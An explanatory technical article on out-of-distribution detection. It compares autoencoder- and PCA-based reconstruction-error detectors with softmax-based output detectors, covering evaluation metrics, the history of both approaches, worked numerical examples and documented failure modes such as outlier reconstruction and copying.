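# Reconstruction-based and output-based out-of-distribution detection: how the two differ and when each fails

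## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and how do the two families differ?

An out-of-distribution detector runs alongside a machine-learning model and raises a warning when an input is unlike the model's training data. For example, a classifier trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs must answer "cat" or "dog" even when it is given a photograph of an aeroplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the classifier may even be confident in its answer if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs. A working detector would flag the photograph so that a person or a fallback routine could take over.

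Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector gives each input a single number, the OOD score, and rejects the input if its score is above a threshold. A higher score means the input is more likely to be OOD, although some authors use the opposite sign. The operator chooses the threshold, and lowering it catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more ID inputs.

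A reconstruction-based detector scores an input by how badly a network reproduces it. An output-based detector computes its score from the numbers the classifier produces in choosing a label.

### Kinds of shift

An input can differ from the training data in appearance or in meaning. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, treats the data as pairs of an input X and a label Y with a joint distribution P(X, Y). Under covariate shift, only P(X) changes. A cat photographed at night or drawn as a cartoon looks different, but "cat" is still the correct label. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, like the aeroplane, so no available label is correct. Semantic shift always changes P(X) too, because a new class also changes how inputs look. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review,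 uses the same division.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Yang and colleagues observe that in most classification work, people expect the model to cope with a change of style, so mainstream OOD detection looks only for new classes. The exception is high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious model might reasonably refuse anything that departs from its training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, add that a vehicle may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never seen. This choice affects how the two families compare, because an alarm on the night-time cat is a success in one study and a false alarm in another. A network that has to reproduce every pixel is likely to react to darkness more strongly than a classifier trained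 to ignore it.

Semantic shift also varies in degree. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, as a fox resembles a dog, while far OOD inputs, such as the aeroplane, are clearly different. There is no agreed boundary between the two.

### An autoencoder and a classifier

Reconstruction-based detectors usually use an autoencoder, a network with two halves. The first half compresses the input into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the second half tries to rebuild the input from the code alone. The narrow layer that holds the code is called the bottleneck, and the set of all possible codes is called the latent space. Training adjusts the network to make the rebuilt images match the originals as closely as possible. It requires no labels because each image is its own target.

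Because the code is too small to hold every detail of every image, the network must encode the features that recur in the training data. In the cat-dog case, these would include fur, ears and muzzles, but not wings or engines. Detection relies on the assumption, which *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) describes as common, that a code optimised for familiar images will represent unfamiliar ones poorly. The OOD score is the reconstruction error, the distance between the input and its rebuilt version.

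A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If a photograph gives a logit of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", softmax gives about 0.95 and 0.05. Logits of −3 and −6 give the same pair, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. It has no output for "neither", so any probability "cat" loses goes to "dog". Output-based detectors instead look for signs of uncertainty, such as an unusually low maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the predicted class.

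A reconstruction score measures how well a model of the training inputs can rebuild an input, and an output score measures how uncertain the classifier is about which known label fits. Users of either score want to know whether the input came from another distribution. Both families work because their scores often match the answer to that question, but both can also flag ID inputs and miss out-of-distribution ones. A photograph of a cat and a dog together is an ordinary ID input, yet the classifier is rightly uncertain which label fits. A cat on an intricately patterned carpet is also ID and may be hard to rebuild. Out-of-distribution inputs can be missed when the classifier confidently labels the aeroplane a dog, or when an autoencoder rebuilds a plain grey wall fairly well although its training set held no walls.

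Part of the problem is more basic than the choice of score. Whether an input is OOD depends on how likely it is under the ID distribution compared with the OOD distribution, and a detector built from ID data alone has no information about the latter. Li and colleagues give an example in which ID inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among ID inputs, so even a perfect model of the ID curve assigns them the same density. Yet if both sources are equally common, 2 is about seven times more likely to be OOD than ID, while −2 is about 400 times more likely to be ID. Every method therefore relies on some assumption, explicit or implicit, about what OOD inputs will look like.

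Two other kinds of detector belong to neither family. Feature-based detectors measure distance or density in a classifier's hidden layers. Density detectors fit a probability model to the training inputs and flag inputs that have low probability under that model.

### What each family needs

| | Reconstruction-based | Output-based |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | None, but the training set should hold only ID inputs | Needed to train the classifier, none afterwards |
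| Access to the protected model | None, if the autoencoder stands alone | Its logits or probabilities |
| Second model | Usually | No |
| Use with regression | Yes | Not directly, as there are no class probabilities |
| Use with a single known class | Yes | No |

The last row follows from how softmax works. With one class there is only one logit, so its probability is 1 for every input. A factory that has only photographs of defect-free parts can train an autoencoder, but it can't train a useful classifier because it has no classes to tell apart.

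Output-based detectors are more convenient when a classifier already exists. Yang and colleagues note that scores computed after training leave the classifier untouched, which is important in production systems where retraining may be too expensive. They attribute the limited popularity of pixel-by-pixel reconstruction to its expensive training. Hodge and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of "filters", which use the protected model's own workings, and "wrappers", which place a second algorithm around it. A filter is efficient, but its performance depends on that of the model it guards, whereas a wrapper can provide an independent check. A standalone autoencoder is also independent, but it has no information about which details matter to the classifier, so it may raise an alarm over a background that would not have affected the classifier's output.

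### Measuring a detector

Researchers mostly compare detectors by two figures, AUROC and FPR95. To illustrate both, suppose a detector scores 20 ID inputs and 5 OOD inputs. Nineteen of the ID inputs receive the even numbers from 2 to 38, and the twentieth, an unusual photograph, receives 60. The OOD inputs receive 21, 37, 50, 70 and 100.

| OOD input's score | ID inputs that it outscores (of 20) | Accepted at a threshold of 38? |
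|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | Yes |
| 37 | 18 | Yes |
| 50 | 19 | No |
| 70 | 20 | No |
| 100 | 20 | No |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs to compare, and the OOD input scores higher in 10 + 18 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 87 of them, so the AUROC is 0.87. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

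FPR95, where FPR stands for "false positive rate", is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Here that means accepting 19 of the 20 ID inputs, so the detector accepts every score up to 38. It also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, which gives an FPR95 of 40%; lower is better. An accepted OOD input counts as a false positive because the convention treats ID as the positive class.

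AUROC and FPR95 can change by very different amounts. If the OOD input with a score of 37 had scored 39 instead, AUROC would have risen from 0.87 to 0.88, while FPR95 would have halved to 20%. Neither metric depends on how rare OOD inputs are in use. If 10 in every 10,000 inputs were OOD and the detector kept its original error rates, it would catch 6 of the 10 and raise about 500 false alarms.

These measures score how well a detector separates ID from OOD inputs, regardless of whether the classifier labels them correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treat detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as separate problems. Their classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, mislabelled 20.7% of the test images. These images came from the same distribution as the training data,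 so a perfect OOD detector would have accepted all of them. The MSP tended to be lower on the mislabelled images, which makes it a useful warning of error, but flagging one of them counts as a mistake in OOD detection.

Conversely, a network can perform almost as well on OOD inputs as on familiar ones. When Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed background noise into speech recordings, the error rate of one of their speech networks rose only from 29.69% to 30.43%. The noisy recordings were still OOD, so a detector would have been correct to flag them, even if accepting them did little harm. Hodge and colleagues, who write for safety engineers, also count as OOD any regions of the training data that the model failed to learn, such as a traffic sign it never mastered. Under that broader definition, a detector should flag some of the mislabelled photographs too.

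### Origins

Both ideas are older than the name "out-of-distribution detection", which Yang and colleagues date to 2017. Reconstruction came first, in the early 1990s, with Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*. Pomerleau used a network that steered a test vehicle from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. He added one output per pixel and trained the network on about three minutes of human driving, both to steer and to reproduce the image. The hidden layer had far fewer units than the image had pixels, so it learned to encode common features such as road edges and lane markers, and the network reproduced images of a fork or an extra lane poorly. On a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path and ended as a two-lane street, the correlation between reconstruction error and steering error was 0.92. The system used the reconstruction error to set the vehicle's speed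 and to choose between networks trained on different roads.

That is a regression task with no classes, and strictly speaking Pomerleau was predicting the network's mistakes, which the unfamiliar road caused. The evidence is also narrow. Pomerleau attributed the success to the small hidden layer and the limited range of training situations, and he left tests outside driving to future work.

Others soon used the same principle for classification. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, trained a network to reconstruct examples of only one class, then assigned a new example to that class if the network could reconstruct it. The later *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks* reports that this method was more accurate than an ordinary supervised network on two of three real-world problems and equally accurate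 on the third. Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues (1995), in *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, trained an autoencoder on measurements from healthy electric motors and found larger errors on measurements from a faulty motor.

The output family took its modern form in 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline. They acknowledged that the MSP is a poor measure of confidence. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. The MSP still distinguished real digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually scored even higher and detection depends only on the order of the scores.

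In the same paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel also present a reconstruction method. They attached a decoder to the classifier to rebuild its input, then trained a few more layers to tell clean inputs from artificially corrupted ones using the reconstruction. On noisy and foreign-language speech, this method raised the average AUROC to 0.97, from 0.80 with the MSP. The comparison was not quite even, because the added layers were trained on corrupted examples (though not with the kinds of noise used in the test) and the MSP was not.

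## How does reconstruction error become a warning signal?

An autoencoder's compressing half is its encoder, E, and its rebuilding half is its decoder, D. A distance function d compares an input x with the rebuilt version, D(E(x)), to give the OOD score:

s(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

Engineers train E and D together, on ID data only, to minimize the average distance. OOD inputs in the training set would undermine the detector. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) notes, citing earlier work, that an autoencoder fairly easily learns to rebuild them too. The engineers then score ID inputs that they held back from training and choose a threshold, such as the value that 95% of those scores fall below. A network usually rebuilds its training examples slightly better than new ones, so a threshold based on training scores would be too low.

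This procedure requires no OOD examples and sets the false-alarm rate at about 5%, but it doesn't measure how many OOD inputs the detector will catch. *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (2025) instead flags the 5% of inputs with the highest errors. That works for choosing which items in a batch to inspect, but it flags one input in twenty even when the batch contains nothing unusual.

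### Distance to a plane

The simplest detector of this kind uses principal component analysis (PCA) and needs no neural network. PCA finds the flat surface (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) with the smallest total squared distance to the training points. It encodes a new point as the nearest position on that surface and decodes it by returning the point at that position. The reconstruction error is therefore the distance from the original point to the surface. Jackson and Mudholkar proposed statistical tests for this distance in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis* (1979), and one application is detecting outliers in industrial quality control.

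The usual distance is the mean squared error (MSE). For an input of n numbers x₁ to xₙ, rebuilt as x̂₁ to x̂ₙ, it is

MSE = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

Suppose each input is a pair of readings from two sensors that normally agree, so the training points lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With a code of one number, PCA finds the diagonal and rebuilds every training point perfectly. A new input, (0.5, 0.7), lies off the diagonal, so PCA rebuilds it as the nearest point on the diagonal, (0.6, 0.6). The errors are −0.1 and 0.1, which both square to 0.01, so the MSE is 0.01.

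Both sensors regularly report values between 0 and 1, so neither reading is unusual on its own, but it is unusual for them to disagree. *Estimation of Dimensions Contributing to Detected Anomalies with Variational Autoencoders* (2018) lists as an advantage of the approach that it can detect a breakdown in the normal relationship between variables, which separate checks on each variable would miss.

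### From planes to curved surfaces

A linear autoencoder, whose layers only multiply and add, learns the same surface as PCA. In the sensor example, its encoder could add the two readings to get a code of 1.2, and its decoder could halve the code to get 0.6 for each sensor. PCA would use a different number as the code but rebuild the same point. More generally, the best linear encoder uses the PCA directions, possibly rescaled or mixed, and the decoder reverses these changes. Adding more linear layers makes no difference, because a chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single one.

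PCA works badly for data that follow a curve because it rebuilds inputs on a flat surface. Suppose the ID inputs lie on the curve y = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best-fitting line is horizontal, at y = 1/3. PCA rebuilds the ID point (1, 1) as (1, 1/3), with an MSE of 0.22, but it rebuilds (0, 1/3), a point well off the curve, with no error, so the OOD point gets the lower score.

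A nonlinear autoencoder can learn the curve itself. If it rebuilds each input as the nearest point on the curve, (1, 1) scores 0, while (0, 1/3) becomes (0, 0) and scores about 0.06. To fit a noisy curve of this shape, Bouman and Heskes used layers of 2, 100, 20, 1, 20, 100 and 2 units, with the single middle unit as the bottleneck.

Nonlinearity is also needed when ID data fall into several groups. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) prove that a linear network that reproduces several flat groups of inputs also reproduces every combination of inputs from them. For example, if it can reproduce (1, 0) and (0, 1), it can also reproduce (1, 1), even if no ID input has both numbers above zero.

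Reconstruction error equals the distance to the learned surface only if the model maps the input to the nearest point on that surface. PCA always does this, but training does not guarantee that a nonlinear autoencoder will. Its error can therefore be larger than the distance, though never smaller.

### Why a bottleneck was expected to help

The method assumes that reconstruction error is higher on OOD inputs than on ID inputs. Training directly encourages low error on ID inputs but, as *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) points out, does not constrain the error on any others. Researchers expected the bottleneck to keep the error on OOD inputs high.

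*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that without any restriction, the best solution would be to copy every input unchanged. Every input would then score 0. The usual argument for a bottleneck starts from the "manifold assumption" that real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than each input has numbers. For example, photographs of one object may contain thousands of pixels but vary mainly with the object's position, the angle and the lighting. A short code can describe those few kinds of variation but not every possible arrangement of pixels.

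An image of 28 by 28 pixels contains 784 numbers. If the code has 16 numbers, the decoder's possible outputs form a surface of at most 16 dimensions inside a 784-dimensional space, and almost any image chosen at random from that space will lie off the surface. Almost all such images look like static, so this is a reason to expect that an autoencoder should reconstruct random noise poorly. It is a much weaker reason to expect poor reconstruction of OOD inputs that share edges, shapes and textures with the training data. Several studies have found OOD inputs that autoencoders reconstruct well, even with a narrow bottleneck.

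A bottleneck that is too narrow loses legitimate ID detail and raises the scores of ID inputs, but one that is too wide can let the network come close to copying its input. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* tested ten widths on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a single digit as the ID class. With the digit 2 as ID, AUROC was 0.87 for a code of two numbers, 0.90 for four and 0.65 for the widest code, which was about as large as the image. With the digit 1 as ID, AUROC stayed above 0.99 at every width. A wide code therefore makes copying possible but does not guarantee it, and the best width depends on the data.

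Engineers can restrict an autoencoder in other ways. A sparse autoencoder may have a large code, but training penalises it for using many of the code's numbers at once. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and must produce the clean original, so copying the input would leave the corruption in place.

### The variational autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder produces one code and one reconstruction for each input, while a variational autoencoder (VAE) produces probability distributions for both. Its encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code. The VAE draws a code at random from these distributions, and in the usual version for continuous data, the decoder uses that code to give a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel. Training favours decoders that make the original pixels probable and penalises code distributions that are far from a standard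 bell curve centred on 0.

An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, turned this network into a detector. Their method draws L codes for an input, calculates how probable the original input is under each of the decoder's L outputs, and takes the average:

reconstruction probability = (1/L) × [p(x | μ₁, σ₁) + … + p(x | μ_L, σ_L)]

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations from the decoder. A low value suggests an OOD input, so reversing the sign gives a score that is higher for inputs more likely to be OOD.

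The standard deviations reduce the penalty for errors in pixels that normally vary. Suppose the decoder's mean is 0.1 away from the true value for two pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the first and 0.2 for the second. MSE penalizes both errors equally, but the logarithm of a bell curve divides the squared error by 2σ², so the penalty is 2 for the first pixel and 0.125 for the second. This scaling also helps when the inputs mix measurements such as temperature and pressure, because the engineer does not have to weight each one by hand.

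An and Cho also argue that using a probability makes the threshold more objective, because 1% means the same thing for any data. That claim is too strong for continuous inputs, where p is a density rather than a probability. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 peaks at a density of about 8, and that figure changes with the units of measurement. The detector therefore still needs a threshold based on held-out data.

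An and Cho tested the method by leaving out one MNIST digit at a time, training on the other nine and treating the missing digit as OOD. Across the ten digits, AUROC averaged 0.73 for the VAE, 0.69 for a denoising autoencoder and 0.59 for PCA. All three did far worse than guessing when the missing digit was 1, with AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.21. On network traffic records, after training on normal traffic only, the VAE scored 0.80 and the autoencoder 0.73 for one type of attack, but the two were almost equal for the other three. The VAE's gains may not come from its OOD score alone, because the VAE and the autoencoder also differed in structure and training.

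### Choosing a distance

The distance function determines which errors count most. If one reconstruction of a 100-pixel image has a single pixel wrong by 1 and another has every pixel wrong by 0.1, both have an MSE of 0.01. The mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them, is 0.01 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Compared with MSE, absolute error therefore gives a faint haze over the whole image more weight relative to a small, sharp scratch.

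Binary cross-entropy, another common choice for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, can distort the score more seriously. For a pixel x rebuilt as x̂, it is

−[x log x̂ + (1 − x) log(1 − x̂)]

A mid-grey pixel (0.5) gives an error of 0.69 even when rebuilt perfectly, while a black pixel (0) gives 0 when rebuilt perfectly and only 0.11 when wrongly rebuilt as 0.1. Images with large black areas therefore tend to get low scores, even when they are unfamiliar.

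Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2020), in *Bayesian Autoencoders*, showed how much the choice of reconstruction loss matters. They trained autoencoders on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and used MNIST digits as OOD inputs. An ordinary autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.23 with binary cross-entropy and 0.98 with squared error. With binary cross-entropy, the digits usually had lower reconstruction error than the clothing. The digits have much more black background, and the share of black pixels in an image correlated strongly with low error.

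These two autoencoders also used different distances in training, but a further comparison suggests that the score itself made the difference. Yong and colleagues took the reconstructions from one VAE, trained with binary cross-entropy, and compared them with the originals in several ways. Binary cross-entropy gave overlapping scores for clothing and digits, but with MSE and two other measures of image similarity, the rebuilt digits scored as less like their originals than the rebuilt clothing did. However, they could not get similarly good results by changing the distance when CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was ID and pictures of house numbers were OOD.

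Squared error compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position, so it can heavily penalize a small shift. Suppose an image consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the network reproduces the stripes perfectly but shifts them by one pixel, every pixel is wrong and the MSE is 1, the highest possible value. A plain mid-grey rectangle would have an MSE of only 0.25, although most people would say that the shifted stripes look more like the original.

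Perceptual distances are meant to match that judgement. They compare the hidden-layer features that another trained network produces for the original and the rebuilt image, which can make the score less sensitive to small shifts and more sensitive to missing structure. In 2020 *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* suggested measuring an autoencoder's error in such a feature space, and some newer detectors reconstruct the features themselves. The score then depends on what the second network has learned to recognise, so a defect that barely changes that network's features may go unnoticed.

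### Where the method fits

Reconstruction is a natural choice for unlabelled data. *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) searches for unusual stars using their spectra, which record how much light a star gives off at each wavelength. It trains ten autoencoders and flags spectra that have a high MSE under several of them, which reduces the influence of any one network's quirks. The reconstructed spectra are smoother than the originals, which helps reveal unusual features but also means that measurement noise adds to the error. A noisy spectrum of an ordinary star may therefore score higher than a clean spectrum of a slightly unusual one.

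The method also works when there is only one normal class, as in the tests with a single MNIST digit, and when the protected system predicts a number or controls a machine. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and reward, includes an autoencoder that can reconstruct a single state, a transition from one state to the next, or a longer stretch of behaviour. Transitions can reveal changes that individual states do not. On an icy road, for example, a car's position and speed may be familiar, but the same pressure on the brakes slows it less than usual. *OOD-RL-Bench* cautions against reading the error as a calibrated probability that something is wrong.

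Reconstruction can also show where the problem is, because the score combines individual errors for each pixel or measurement. In factory inspection, a network trained on undamaged products tends to leave scratches and blemishes out of its reconstruction, so the largest errors mark the damaged area. *Finding Outliers in a Haystack* (2025) applies this idea to large scenes made of 3D points, using an autoencoder that learns what a scene normally contains.

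The feature with the largest error is not always the cause, however. In the sensor example, the readings 0.5 and 0.7 contribute equally to the score, even if only one sensor is broken. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) addresses this problem with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the factors that jointly produced it. This can divide the error more carefully, but the training data in this example show only that the two sensors should agree, so identifying the faulty one requires other evidence.

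## Why do autoencoders reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs well?

The two-sensor detector scores the readings (0.5, 0.7) at 0.01 because the sensors disagree slightly. It scores (100, 100) at 0, although no training reading was above 1. The second pair is much further from the training data, but it scores lower because the reconstruction error here measures only how much the two readings disagree.

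*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) calls this failure "outlier reconstruction". Ideally, as *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* explains, the reconstruction error would rise as inputs became less probable under the ID distribution, but ordinary training does not enforce this. The learned surface can extend past the training data or across gaps in it, the network can nearly copy any input, and some inputs are so simple that almost any network can reconstruct them. These causes can occur together, but they need different fixes.

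### Beyond the edge of the data

Bouman and Heskes use the term "out-of-bounds reconstruction" for accurate reconstruction of an input far from all training data. Building on work from 1988, they prove that every PCA detector has this fault.

First subtract the training mean from each input and write the result as a row x of n numbers. Let V be the matrix whose d columns are the directions that PCA keeps. These directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so VᵀV = I, the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Encoding x gives xV, and decoding that gives xVVᵀ. Now take any code c and let a = cVᵀ be the point that it decodes to. The reconstruction of a is

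aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

so its error is zero whatever the value of c. In the sensor example, the mean is (0.5, 0.5) and V is the single column (1/√2, 1/√2). A code of about 140.7 decodes to (99.5, 99.5), and adding the mean back gives (100, 100).

The second step is to show that a can be arbitrarily far from the training data. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from a training point to a is the squared distance from the training point to the nearest point on the surface, plus the squared distance from that nearest point to a. As a moves outward along the surface from the outer edge of the training data, the second term grows without limit for every training point.

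The same proof applies to linear autoencoders that have reached the best possible solution. Their encoder is VC, for some invertible matrix C, and their decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ, so any rescaling or mixing by C cancels out.

This proof shows that such inputs exist, but not how often they occur. A random fault would usually push the readings off the diagonal, but a mistake in the units could multiply both readings by 100 and leave them on it. An upper limit on each sensor's readings would catch that mistake, so an engineer might well check both the limits and the reconstruction error.

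Nonlinear networks can fail in the same way. Most use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose an encoder adds the two sensor readings, passes the sum through a ReLU, and sends the result to a decoder that halves it to reconstruct each reading. For (100, 100), the sum is positive, so the ReLU leaves it at 200 and the decoder reconstructs both readings perfectly.

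In a larger network, each ReLU is either on or off for a given input, and the network is linear apart from a constant wherever none of them switches. Bouman and Heskes suggest that few or no units switch beyond the edge of the training data, so the learned surface continues straight outward. If the encoder and decoder don't match perfectly there, the error eventually grows with distance.

They tested this idea on pairs of numbers. One small ReLU network, trained on 100 points from a single round cluster, reconstructed points almost perfectly in an area well outside the cluster, with lower error than in much of the area that the training points occupied. Networks trained on noisy points along the curve y = x² had even larger areas of near-perfect reconstruction away from their training data. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off for very large or very small inputs, did not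 extend its surface past the single cluster. But deep networks with sigmoids are harder to train, which is one reason ReLUs are more common.

For images, engineers often put a sigmoid at the end of the decoder to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, so no reconstruction can contain a value like 100. Bouman and Heskes found failures even with this limit. They trained an autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7 with a code of only two numbers, so that they could plot every code. They then decoded an image from each point on the plot and measured how well the network reconstructed it. One image, from an area away from the training codes, had some features of the training digits but did not look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47, about 600 times higher. They describe these errors as MSEs, but 8.47 is too large for an average over pixels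 between 0 and 1, so the figures are probably totals.

An attacker could search for such images, but a camera might never produce one. The decoder had generated the image, so it was on the learned surface from the start. Whether the failures occurred also depended on the choice of digits, the random starting weights and the number of passes through the training data. When Yamaç and colleagues rebuilt this network and tested it on the seven digits left out of training, it had an AUROC of 0.87. The same design can therefore rank most real OOD digits correctly and still have areas where it fails completely.

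### Between and across groups of training data

Suppose a machine runs either slowly, with both sensors near 0.1, or fast, with both near 0.9, and never at a speed in between. PCA fits one line through both groups. The readings (0.5, 0.5) lie on the line and score 0, although the machine never produces them in normal use. PCA reconstructs an ordinary high-speed reading of (0.85, 0.95) as (0.9, 0.9), giving it a score of 0.0025.

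The outputs of a nonlinear autoencoder form a surface that can curve but can't easily split into separate pieces. The encoder and decoder are continuous, so a small change in the code changes the output only slightly. If the training data form two separate groups, the output has to cross the gap between them as the code moves from one group's values to the other's. Yoon and colleagues demonstrated this with two separate clusters of points and a code of one number. Points midway between the clusters had lower reconstruction errors than some of the training points.

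Sigmoid units do not prevent this failure. When the training data formed two clusters, Bouman and Heskes found a band between them where a sigmoid network had lower errors than on many training points. They found a similar effect in a network trained on images of the digits 0 and 1. Where the codes for the two digits met, the decoder produced a blend of a 0 and a 1 with an error of 0.022, while every training image had an error of at least 1.61.

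Filling gaps is sometimes desirable, because a detector without some ability to do so would reject every new style of handwriting. The same network accurately rebuilt 1s drawn at an unusual slant, whose codes lay at the edge of those for the digit 1. Most people would accept these as in-distribution. Reconstruction training cannot distinguish useful gap-filling, such as between two slants, from harmful gap-filling, such as between two digits.

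An autoencoder may also be able to reconstruct an OOD input by combining parts of ID inputs. Yoon and colleagues trained autoencoders on nine MNIST digits and used the tenth as OOD. AUROC was 0.90 when the missing digit was 8, but only 0.54 for 7 or 9 and 0.13 for 1. They suggest that the other digits contain the necessary strokes, and note that a 4 laid over a 7 looks like a 9. This explanation is plausible, but 1 is also the simplest digit to draw, and this test can't separate the effect of shared strokes from that of simplicity.

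Yamaç and colleagues call the reconstruction of such combinations "join blindness". Their autoencoder, trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 as ID data, reconstructed 1s with small errors and 8s with large ones. They then trained a second autoencoder on the first one's codes, with an added penalty for reproducing corrupted codes, and it turned most of the 1s into shapes like 7s. This fits their view that the first autoencoder had kept information about the 1s that was not typical of any training digit.

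### Copying

When Yoon and colleagues gave an autoencoder a three-number code for inputs of only two numbers, it came close to learning the identity function, which returns every input unchanged.

The single-digit MNIST tests in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* show how detection changes as the bottleneck widens. These are some of the AUROCs:

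| Numbers in the code | Digit 0 as ID | Digit 1 as ID | Digit 2 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.810 |
| 32 | 0.957 | 0.998 | 0.738 |
| 128 | 0.854 | 0.999 | 0.715 |
| 256 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.699 |
| 798 | 0.905 | 0.998 | 0.652 |

The results for digit 0 fluctuate, and with only one result per width, it is hard to tell how much of that is chance. Even the widest network probably could not copy every image because, judging by the layer sizes, its earlier layers reduced each image to 98 numbers (two 7-by-7 grids) before the bottleneck. The decline for digit 2 therefore seems to reflect a growing ability to reconstruct other digits, which is a weaker fault than copying but harms detection in the same way.

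Yong and colleagues attribute their poor results with CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers (SVHN) as OOD to copying. With squared error and a code of 100 numbers, AUROC was 0.038, so the house number had a lower error than the CIFAR-10 photograph in about 96% of pairs. The reconstructed house numbers closely resembled the originals, and restricting the network further did not help.

But copying alone can't explain this result, because a perfect copier would give all inputs the same score and its AUROC would be 0.5. An AUROC near zero means that the network consistently reconstructed house numbers with lower error than photographs like those it was trained on. Yoon and colleagues also got a low AUROC (0.175) on this pair of datasets, but their CIFAR-10 autoencoder detected random noise perfectly, so at least that network was not copying every input.

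An ordinary autoencoder tested by Yamaç and colleagues came closer to real copying. They trained it on high-quality photographs and tested it on blurred, noisy, rainy and underwater ones. Its reconstructions scored 63.0 decibels on clean photographs and 62.7 on the most blurred ones, both nearly perfect. On this scale, 10 more decibels mean a tenfold reduction in squared error. Across 16 tests of different kinds of degradation, its average AUROC at detecting degraded photographs was 0.504, about the same as guessing.

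Researchers disagree about how far a narrow code solves the problem. In *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) reject the claim that autoencoders fail because they learn the identity function. Their proof considers the two linear layers around the code, which map D numbers to a code of d numbers and back. Copying the D numbers requires W₁W₂ = I, where W₁ is D × d and W₂ is d × D. This gives D² equations with 2Dd unknowns, and they conclude that no solution exists when d < D/2.

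Counting equations is not a rigorous test in general, but a standard result supports and strengthens their conclusion. The product W₁W₂ has a rank of at most d, while the identity matrix has a rank of D, so these layers can't copy every possible set of D numbers when d is less than D.

Either version stops a network from copying every input, but the network can still accurately rebuild a particular tumour. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that networks with a narrow enough code still rebuilt some abnormal regions. Bouman and Heskes chose their two-number code partly to rule out copying, and their network still failed. Narrowing the code therefore doesn't remove the other causes of good reconstruction.

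Cai and colleagues argue that an autoencoder's code should hold exactly as much information as normal images require. They trained autoencoders with codes of different widths on healthy scans and measured how well reconstruction error identified abnormal ones. They used two chest X-ray datasets, RSNA and VinDr-CXR, and two brain scan datasets.

| Numbers in the code | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
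|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

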